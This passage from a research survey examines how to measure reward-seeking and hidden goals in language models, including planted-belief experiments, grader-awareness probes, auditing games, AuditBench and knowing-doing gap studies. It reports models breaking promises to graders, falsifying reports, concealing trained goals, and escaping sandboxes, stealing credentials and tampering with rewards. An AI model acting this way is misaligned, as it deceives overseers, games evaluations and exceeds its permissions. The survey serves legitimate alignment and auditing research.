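Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewards completion. So the model was already dishonest without the documents, and those describing a grader that rewards honesty made it honest. An evaluator who saw only the 9% rate would probably trust the model, although it breaks most of its promises when it believes that the grader rewards something else.

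In one run, the late checkpoint's chain of thought included leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure, even if the agent completes the task. The reasoning then moved to a prediction that the grader would run unit tests, and ended with a decision to promise not to use the tool but use it anyway. This run fits motivational divergence well. Højmark and colleagues chose the example for its clarity, but they report that this choice was often explicit in the chain of thought. They found the same pattern in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

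The experiment has fewer controls than the one on coding style. It tested only disagreements between the grader and the leadership, so it can't show whether the late checkpoint would have responded as strongly to a disagreement between, for example, users and leadership. The documents also described situations much like the test, which may have made the lesson unusually easy to apply. On the early checkpoint, both versions reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

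### What the documents change

The measurement works only if the model acts as if the documents were true. Højmark and colleagues had other language models scan about 80,000 runs for signs that a model doubted the planted information, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They found one case, in which a Redwood model raised the possibility that the information about graders was a red herring. This suggests that models rarely wrote down such doubts, but the scan could not detect doubts they left unwritten. More capable models may also be better at recognizing planted beliefs.

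A model's goal can distort a test of its beliefs. The researchers gave the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which leadership and EU law disagreed, then asked it what EU law preferred. It answered correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 100% when it had read only the documents about EU law. In a closer analysis of the conflicting case, the model recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers and then gave the one leadership would like. Someone who took the wrong answers at face value would conclude that the documents had failed to teach the model about EU law. The gap may likewise reflect both whom a model wants to please and whose preferences it recalls.

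Training on documents can also change the disposition the researchers want to measure. Before this training, the three models with known favorites sided with those favorites in around 70% of conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in only 37–46%, although each still clearly preferred its own target. The results may also vary between training runs. In five repeats of one setting, the rate of comprehensions stayed within six points, but any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents.

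A large gap doesn't show whether the grader's approval is a terminal goal for the model or an instrumental one, pursued, for example, to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking because they look the same while a grader is present. One could separate them by adding documents saying that the grader still scores every output but nobody uses the scores. The model should then stop seeking approval if it wanted it only as a means, but not if it valued it as an end.

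A gap near zero is even harder to interpret. The model may give the grader no weight, or it may give both parties equal weight. It may also follow something the experiment left out, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models. Or it may give the grader a lot of weight but fail to recall the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their procedure repeatedly before it worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean the setup is poor. Kimi K2.5's choices in the promise task were also almost uninformative, because it almost never used one of the two styles of error handling, whatever it had read.

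For these reasons, a zero gap is much more informative if the same model, on the same tasks, responds strongly to another planted belief. For example, if the model reliably followed the users' preferences over the grader's, a failure to learn from the documents couldn't explain why it ignored the grader.

### Awareness of graders inside Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with the model, describes the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects". According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the model's activations detected signs that the model was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned it.

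Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a test for awareness of a grader that the text didn't mention. Anthropic used a tool to translate the activations at 50 random tokens from each programming episode into short English descriptions. Another model then judged whether the episode showed this awareness. Most cases were "nominal", meaning that Claude only registered that a grader exists. In "exploitative" cases, Claude considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

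Both kinds of awareness were more common in training environments where Anthropic saw a high risk that the model could exploit its grader, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Both increased in these environments during training, especially nominal awareness. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

The translation tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic also compared the activations with directions computed from pairs of phrases, such as "The Assistant is writing code" with and without a mention of grading. The results largely agreed with the tool's descriptions. Anthropic also tried to find this awareness of grading with sparse autoencoders, but failed. These analyses used a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways, so the trend may not hold for the released model.

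Anthropic then steered the model against these directions during programming tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. Anthropic believes graders had encouraged all three habits. So the representation of a grader affected the model's behavior, but mostly in superficial ways, and suppressing it caused no striking increase in misaligned behavior. Anthropic did not test whether strengthening the representation would make the model exploit its graders more.

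The phrases with and without a mention of grading also differ in length, and some mention training, so steering may have suppressed more than awareness of a grader. Anthropic's control was a direction computed from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving. A closer control would use the sentence about writing code and add a phrase as long as the one about grading, but on a different topic.

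In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, Højmark and colleagues call Anthropic's results evidence of grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can notice its grader and still do what the user wants. Combining the two methods would be more informative. Researchers could train two copies of a model to have opposite beliefs about the grader, then steer both against the representation of a grader while they work. If the gap between the copies shrank and their programs remained just as good, this would be evidence that the representation helps make the model follow the grader.

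## Checking the methods on models trained to have a known goal

No one knows how reward-seeking o3 or Claude is, so no one can say whether a measurement of it is correct. Researchers can instead train a model to have a particular goal and check whether a method finds it. Højmark and colleagues did this with their three models trained to please one party, and Rajcic and Søgaard also knew the tasks that their probes failed to recover from the weights of small networks. But in both cases, the people testing the method already knew what it was supposed to find.

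### A goal built from invented errors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal and had other researchers look for it. (This is a different Marks from the one who studied feedback on film reviews.) The model was meant to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew the high score was a mistake. Reward models learn to imitate human ratings and then supply the reward when developers train a chatbot.

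Training can easily produce a habit, but it is harder to control which goal lies behind the habit. The researchers therefore proceeded in steps:

1. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. They trained Haiku on AI-written memos, articles and paper abstracts that discuss these errors, which a fictional Oxford study had supposedly discovered.
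3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then by reinforcement learning. The examples left out situations where the other five could apply, and the reward ignored those five.
4. They also trained it to conceal the goal when questioned.

The trained model exploited the five held-out errors much more often than ordinary Haiku did, for example by ending poems with verses about the poem itself. A model that had learned only 47 habits would not be expected to exploit the other five errors. Two other sets of five held-out errors gave similar results.

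The researchers also tested reward-model errors that had not appeared in the model's training. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new error, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless code blocks. Then they asked a question about a different article and checked whether the answer exploited the error. For comparison, they used articles that attributed such preferences to mathematicians, academic reviewers and others. The model came to follow the reward models' preferences more than those of the other groups, so it had not just become more suggestible.

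### Knowing about the errors and exploiting them

After training on the documents but before step 3, the model exploited the errors about as rarely as ordinary Haiku. It had probably already learned them, because the finished model could list all 52 when asked about the Oxford study, and step 3 gave it no examples of the held-out five. In another experiment, models that got the later training without the documents showed much less of the sycophantic behavior. The behavior therefore spread to the held-out errors only when the model had both learned about the errors and gone through step 3.

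This experiment separates knowing about a goal from pursuing it more cleanly than the coding model's training did, because the researchers varied the two independently. It doesn't show what the model represents while adding chocolate to a recipe. The model may represent that the user would not want chocolate, or it may simply include what reward models rate highly.

The answer key is also limited because it is based on behavior. Marks and colleagues count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, including new ones. This resembles the loosest of the three criteria for a driving goal, but it also requires the behavior to hold broadly. An internal method that finds the planted goal therefore agrees with a good behavioral test, but no one has independently established how the network stores the goal or whether it pursues high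 scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

### A blind audit by four teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. They had to explain why it wrote verses about its own poems and list other behaviors with the same cause.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Time taken | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | An internal feature that responds to text about reward-model errors | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
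| 2 | The same | Odd behaviors, then a similar feature | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Forced openings to the model's replies, then keyword search | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations only | Did not find it | over 14 hours | over 70 |

The sparse autoencoder feature that helped Team 1 succeed may just have matched the topic of the sentence used to find it. One researcher entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features it activated, one of which led to the documents about the Oxford study. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary search by meaning, which didn't use the audited model at all, and one of those documents came up in 20th place.

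Sparse autoencoders had a clearer advantage when the search started from an example of the behavior, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate. Semantic search usually failed on these examples, but the autoencoders' features still led to the documents. In ordinary conversations, a feature for reward-model errors was also active at the start of 96% of assistant turns.

The successful teams mainly discovered what the model knew, and the documents made it easy to guess its goal from that. Auditors could check their method by running it on the copy that had read the documents but not yet learned to exploit them. If they found the same features in that copy and reported the same goal, the method would be detecting what the model knows rather than the goal that drives its behavior.

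Causal interventions could help, but they gave a strange result on this model. Marks and colleagues strengthened and weakened individual features and measured the change in the probability of exploiting an error. The features for reward-model errors had large effects, but for some errors, strengthening them made exploitation less likely, which the researchers could not explain. Someone who did the same experiment on an ordinary model might conclude that the feature works against the behavior.

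### Reading the goal in words

The three successful teams had access to training data that spelled out the model's secret. Natural goals may never appear in writing, so it would be better to read the goal from the model itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool for this from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the text. Training reduces the error

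$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true, but an accurate description should make the vector easier to reconstruct.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI agent auditing the altered Haiku with the tool, but without access to the training data, found the underlying motivation in 12–15% of audits. Without the tool, the agent succeeded in less than 3% of audits, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them.

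However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on earlier work on the same model to choose which layer to read. That work had located the relevant feature just before the middle of the network. When the tool was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Researchers could not choose the layer this way for a model with an unknown goal. Because the descriptions can contain false details, the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens.

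An audit also counted as successful if it showed that the model knew its odd behaviors exploit documented errors in reward models. This again gives credit for finding what the model knows. Testing the tool on the decoy copy would show how often it reports the same motivation in a model that doesn't act on it.

### AuditBench

A method can do well on one planted goal by luck. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and favorable feedback given only to Anthropic's researchers. They made 56 models by teaching each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and by using two kinds of training to teach the model not to confess.

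An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many opening passages for the target model to continue as plain text. The tools that read or change activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training explicitly penalized confessions, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

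Some of these failures came from the investigator. On a model trained to write programs that only handle the given test cases, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input format of programming problems. The investigator saw them but still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Similar evidence did help it discover a bias against AI regulation, which it found in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it.

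Low scores can also reflect a poor version of a method. Steering the models toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because they often reported faults they didn't have. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved version that found 83–91% of the behaviors in the models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% for the original. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that a small add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviors outperformed every white-box and black-box method on the benchmark.

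The labels on these test models can also be wrong, because training doesn't always produce the intended behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed the behavior it was trained to have in over half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven of the 13 passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, that result may be fairly accurate.

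AuditBench is also less informative than the altered Haiku for comparing represented objectives with the goals that drive behavior. A model that gets more excited as a conversation goes on has a habit, and an auditor can find that habit without a theory of the model's goal. AuditBench tests whether models show the planted behavior, but it has nothing like the five held-out errors to show whether a common goal drives several behaviors.

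### Whether planted goals are easier to find

Planting a goal usually means training briefly on material about one subject, and this leaves unusual marks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, recorded activations on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after such training. They then took the average difference,

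$$\bar\delta=\operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}}),$$

and translated it into words or added it to the activations as the model wrote. In a model that had read false facts about baking, the difference pointed to cooking even though the web texts had nothing to do with it.

An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without it reached 39%, although it could ask ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because a model trained only on texts about cakes can reduce its error by always representing cakes a little. When they removed the difference from the activations, predictions got worse on the training texts but better on other text in two of the three models tested.

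A tool that works by detecting these marks might find nothing in a model that acquired its goal in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues proposed mixing unrelated text into the training documents. Adding one such text for every ten documents substantially reduced the marks, but it also weakened some of the planted beliefs.

Mixing unrelated data into the training is not a reliable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often. They then looked for the quirk in versions trained with and without unrelated data, using a model trained to answer questions about activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk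 clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Building the quirk into a stage of the model's original training often made it harder to find. Training a fresh model on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk also made it harder to find, with success falling from 41.1% to 16.3% on average. This may be because the fresh model copies the behavior without being trained on the peculiar material, and so carries fewer traces of it. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, but the result shows that an interpretability tool can score very differently on two models that behave similarly.

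Planting a goal can also make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many such models had lost some of their general ability. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, a simple method that translates activations into likely words worked better on models with more of their general knowledge intact (a correlation of 0.76). The models differed in other ways too, so the damage may not be the cause. To limit it, Wang and colleagues blend the original weights with the trained ones,

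$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}},$$

and choose $q$ to preserve the behavior while keeping the model otherwise close to normal.

Planted goals are therefore not always easier to detect than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its goal secret, which a model with a natural goal might not do. A method's success or failure on a planted goal may not carry over to a natural one. The best reply to the objection is to test methods on many models that behave the same but were trained differently, including some trained in realistic ways. Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend varying the training, because nobody knows which version most resembles future models.

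### A reward-seeker from flawed training

Researchers can give a model flawed training and see what it learns, instead of describing a goal in documents. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that Anthropic put a model the size of Claude Opus through large-scale reinforcement learning, using many of the company's real training environments that had exploitable flaws. Anthropic considers the result a plausible proxy for what training could produce without its efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

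The bad behavior spread well beyond ordinary hacks such as exploiting a faulty test. In simulated tests, the model escaped its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked systems belonging to Anthropic and other organizations to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Since these actions would also raise its score, they fit a general goal of scoring well.

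But the model also gave advice on building biological weapons when a researcher asked for it. It is less clear how this would help a model score well than how stealing an answer key would. The model may have predicted that its grader would reward any compliant answer, or the training may have weakened its refusals in a way unrelated to reward. Bad behavior across many situations is therefore not enough to show that one goal has spread to all of them.

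This makes the model's goal less certain than the altered Haiku's, which the researchers chose and then checked on errors they had held back. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help. If the model gives dangerous advice because it seeks reward, a copy that believes graders reward refusals should refuse much more often than a copy that believes the opposite.

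## Language model agents that know the better action and do not take it

An agent can know which action is better and not take it, even when it isn't seeking a grader's approval. Researchers studying decision-making in language models call this the knowing-doing gap, often without checking whether a competing goal explains the choice. To measure it, they need tasks where they can check what the model knows separately from what it does.

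*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on bandit problems. The model chooses among colored buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. It isn't told these averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It can keep pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far, or try others that may give more.

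The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to follow a standard algorithm for this problem called UCB (upper confidence bound). In the version that the model wrote down, each button gets the score

$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of presses and $n$ is the number of times the model has pressed that button. The algorithm picks the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses, and it is infinite for a button that the model has never pressed.

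In one example, the model had pressed the blue button 4 times and the green button 7 times. It gave blue a score of 1.17 and green 1.47, though its own formula gives 1.58 and 1.62. It gave the other buttons infinite scores and wrote that they had priority. It then pressed green, on the grounds that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

Schmied and colleagues counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. They give the share of correct rationales as 87% in one place and 89% in another, and the shares in their breakdown of the actions add up to 90%.

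| Action after a correct rationale | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions with a correct rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: the best-scoring button among those already pressed | 58.1% | 64% |
| The button that UCB prescribes | 21.6% | 24% |
| Any other button | 10.6% | 12% |

The researchers counted a choice as following UCB if the best-scoring button among those already pressed also had the highest score overall. Every choice in the greedy row therefore passed over a button the model had never pressed. To identify the better action, the model only had to notice an unpressed button. Prompts that stressed the priority of infinite scores made little difference.

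These errors are weaker evidence of a failure to act on knowledge than they first appear. Greedy choices consistently pursue a reward the model already expects, so a competing preference could explain them. The prescribed button is also not always the more profitable one. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, Gemma 2 27B lost less reward than UCB did. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) found that models trained to imitate UCB came to outperform it by exploring less. Gemma did clearly fail to follow the algorithm it had been told to follow and had just worked through.

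### What training changed, and how later models compare

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, using the buttons' payouts as the reward. Both models generally lost less reward afterwards. With ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Before training, this model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if it paid badly. Training cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but it stayed high for histories with many. Adding a bonus of 1 for trying a new button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

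Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. But the two smaller models struggled to compute the UCB scores, so the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model, which had not had this training. The trained models explored more and got more reward, but the results don't show that they acted more often on what they had worked out. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a later method that repeatedly trains a model on its own most successful runs.

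*PaperGuide* (2026) used a version of the test with three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the right button in only 13.7% of decisions, and pressed it in 41.6% of those cases. For PaperGuide-7B, a model trained to read scientific papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Both models followed their correct reasoning more often than Gemma 2 27B did, but with three buttons, choosing at random would match the reasoning a third of the time. Their main problem was that they rarely identified the right button.

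Evidence about stronger models comes from other tasks, where they still sometimes act badly even when they have correct information. In those tasks, it is harder to establish that the model knew which action was better.

### A reference policy with the same information

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts models in charge of an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, change over time. The agent sees only noisy symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Every week it places an order and writes down its reasons.

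High costs could mean that the agent misread the symptoms, or that it read them correctly and ordered badly. Comparing the agent with a policy that can see the hidden conditions would mix these two failures together. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference policy that gets exactly the same observations as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes the cheapest of a small set of actions. At the other extreme, a simple rule ignores the symptoms and always orders up to a fixed stock level. The agent's skill score is

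$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{reference}}},$$

where each $C$ is a total cost. In one run, the simple rule cost \$9,101, the reference policy \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539. The model's score was therefore 0.26, meaning that it saved about a quarter of what the reference policy saved. An agent's actions never affect the hidden conditions, so all three faced the same shocks.

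| Model | Hidden problems it named | Skill score | Ran out of stock in weeks with a diagnosed problem | Ran out of stock in weeks with an undiagnosed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |

The four models named about the same share of the problems, usually in the week each problem began. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 did worse overall than the rule that ignores all symptoms. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, rather than at working out what is happening.

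The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks that ended without enough stock, counting only weeks in which the model had diagnosed the problem. It is a poor measure of the gap between knowing and doing. The models ran out more often in weeks when they had diagnosed the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier, and an agent that spends far too much on protection will rarely run out. Checking how often the reference policy runs out in the same weeks could help correct for severity.

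The detection figures also don't count false alarms. An agent that named all six conditions every week would detect every problem immediately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 named problems slightly faster than the other two models, but this may be because they named more conditions overall. If so, some of their wasted spending would reflect wrong beliefs.

In some runs, agents diagnosed a problem correctly but responded badly. Claude Sonnet 5 recognized in one run that a port was congested, but with no stock left it declined to order more because it already had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck behind that congestion. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although it sold about 20 a week and had 117 on the way. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. It mentioned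 price spikes but never fixed its freight rate in 87% of the runs that contained one.

I don't think all of these are cases of knowing the better action. Claude Sonnet 5 knew that the port was congested but seems not to have worked out what this meant for its own shipments. The reference policy also uses the true probabilities with which problems start and end, while the models get only a description in words. The skill score therefore reflects poor planning and the lack of those probabilities, as well as any failure to act on a conclusion the model has reached.

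### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, checked more of the facts that a decision depends on. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, and 17 fast systems, most of them built to pick an action from a list in a single pass without writing any reasoning. The 19,663 situations came from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. In each one, the researchers asked the system for the next action and, separately, asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

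For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This share is high partly because the systems often got all the facts right. GPT-6.1 did so in 94% of situations, so most of its wrong actions would fall there even if factual accuracy had no bearing on its actions. More informatively, the six systems chose the wrong action 10–21% of the time when they had all the facts right and 30–38% of the time when they had at least one wrong.

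Li and colleagues computed the shortest plans exactly in three simulators and found that 5–42% of the actions marked as errors were optimal, depending on the system and the simulator. Among the errors GPT-6.1 made when it had all the facts right, the share was 34% in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in the third. The gap in the strongest model is therefore smaller than its headline figure of 85% suggests.

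The factual questions may also leave out something that the decision requires. To rule this out, Li and colleagues constructed 1,200 situations where the answers determine the action. Each situation has an ordered list of four rules. The system must follow the first rule whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. A history of events establishes eight facts. The rules depend on four of them, and the other four are distractors that suggest plausible actions outside the rules.

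This experiment, together with another on household tasks, separates three ways of acting wrongly after reading correctly.

**Failing to combine facts.** JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts, but did so only 79% of the time when it had to work from the history. In half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one whose condition also held. Adding the four relevant facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97%, while adding the four distractors lowered it to 75%. An ordinary program that applied the rules to JEV's own answers to the factual questions chose the right action in 99.6% of cases.

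Clef, an open model from Cloudflare, mostly chose actions that a distractor suggested. Removing the distractors from the history raised its accuracy from 59% to 92%, but raised JEV's accuracy by only 8 points. Both systems have the relevant knowledge, but different changes to the input improve their choices.

**Choosing the wrong next sub-goal.** In 644 situations from a simulated household, JEV chose the correct action 72% of the time. Giving it the facts relevant to the decision raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance, raised it by 16. In 41% of its errors, JEV got every fact right but named the wrong sub-goal when asked. In another 37%, it got both the facts and the sub-goal right but still chose the wrong action.

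JEV's failure to combine facts comes closest to a strict knowing-doing gap, because making the knowledge easier to use corrects the choice, and a rival goal isn't needed to explain the errors. Even so, JEV may not have worked out the facts when it was choosing. It could answer when asked about a particular fact, but in a single pass it may not have looked up all four and applied the rules in order. Errors involving the wrong sub-goal are different, because the system knew the facts but not what to do next.

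GPT-6.1, which can write out intermediate steps, failed differently on the constructed situations. It was right 93% of the time when given the history and every time when given only the facts. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so its own answers to the factual questions didn't help. Most of its remaining mistakes seem to come from misreading the history.

Li and colleagues showed the gap more directly in a test with customer-service policies. They changed one field in a record so that the policy required a different action. Four of the strongest fast systems answered every factual question about the changed records correctly but switched to a different action in only 22–57% of cases.

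### Dividing a bad move into two parts

These studies measure a model's knowledge by asking questions or reading its explanations. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated this knowledge from activations. They ran gpt-oss-20b through a text maze with a key and a locked door, similar to the mazes in which Arghal and colleagues had decoded a blurred map. The analysis covers 3,194 decisions, all in the same 9×9 grid.

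The method has three steps:

1. Probes read the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. Combining their outputs gives a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$, which serves as the model's decoded belief.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann choice rule infers how much the model values each state, as a linear function of the activations. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the inferred value of the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$.
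3. The belief and the values together show how much value the chosen move $a$ gives up.

The total loss is the expected regret,

$$\Delta=\mathbb E_{s\sim q}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

This compares the chosen move with the best move in each possible state and averages the difference according to the decoded belief. Okcu and colleagues then split it into two parts, $\Delta=R+I$:

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{s\sim q}[Q(s,a')]-\mathbb E_{s\sim q}[Q(s,a)],$$

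$$I=\mathbb E_{s\sim q}[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')]-\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{s\sim q}[Q(s,a')].$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is how much worse the chosen move is than the best single move for an agent with that belief and those values. $I$, the value of the missing information, is how much more such an agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before moving. A perfect decision-maker with the same belief would still lose $I$, but not $R$.

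In a constructed example from the paper, the agent is unsure where it is and moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would be the best choice under that uncertainty, with an expected value of 3.95. If the agent could learn its position before choosing, its expected value would be 5.34. The loss from not making the best choice is therefore $R=3.95-2.47=1.48$, and the loss from not knowing its position is $I=5.34-3.95=1.39$, for a total loss of 2.87.

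The researchers computed these quantities for moves that the model had to make immediately and for moves that it made after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that reasoning makes the model's moves fit its beliefs and values better, even though the beliefs become less certain. The total falls by only 15% because the rise in $I$ offsets about half the fall in $R$. The same pattern appears in states held out from probe training, where $R$ falls from 0.316 to 0.199 and $I$ rises from 0.384 to 0.472.

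$I$ measures information that the probes fail to recover, even though the prompt shows the whole maze and whether the agent has the key. The probes identified the agent's exact position in 34.8% of held-out cases without reasoning and in only 13.1% after it. The model may have become less certain of the position, or it may have stored the position less clearly at the tokens that the probes read. A rise in $I$ therefore doesn't show that the model needed more information.

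### How far the estimate of the gap can be trusted

The estimate of $R$ depends on the inferred values, which predict the model's moves poorly. In held-out states, they predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time, and always guessing the most common move might do better.

When the model's move differs from the move the inferred values favor, the model may have acted against its own values, or the researchers may have inferred the wrong values. $R$ counts both as a belief-action gap. Suppose the model prefers to walk along walls, but the inferred values don't reflect this. Each step along a wall would then add to $R$, although the model is doing what it prefers.

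The fall in $R$ from 0.467 to 0.268 is ambiguous for the same reason. The researchers fitted the values separately for moves with and without reasoning, and the fit was better with reasoning. A better fit would tend to lower $R$ even if the model followed its preferences equally closely in both cases, so part of the fall may reflect the better fit rather than a smaller gap between the model's preferences and its moves.

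$R$ would also be above zero for an agent that followed the fitted choice rule exactly, because this rule sometimes picks a worse move. For example, suppose that the agent knows its state, one move has a value of 0.5, and the other three have a value of 0. With $\beta=1$, the setting that Okcu and colleagues used, the agent picks the best move with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+3}=0.355.$$

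Its average $R$ is then $0.645\times0.5=0.32$, which is between the two published means. Those means would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline like this, computed from simulated agents that follow the fitted values.

As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value model to the moves of a planner that always takes a shortest path. In a separate experiment with a four-room maze, this raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations contain a clearer ranking of how well each move serves the task than the model's behavior shows. The result rules out the possibility that the activations contain too little information to fit a good value model, but it doesn't show that the language model itself had ranked the moves. A planner's moves follow a consistent rule, and a value model could learn that rule from activations that encode little more than the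 agent's position. The language model's moves also included some deliberate randomness, which makes them harder to predict.

The most direct evidence of a gap comes from three decisions in which gpt-oss-20b tried to walk into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This evidence doesn't depend on the value model. But there are only three cases, which the researchers selected because gpt-oss-20b had failed in them, and it may not have considered the wall when it chose the move.

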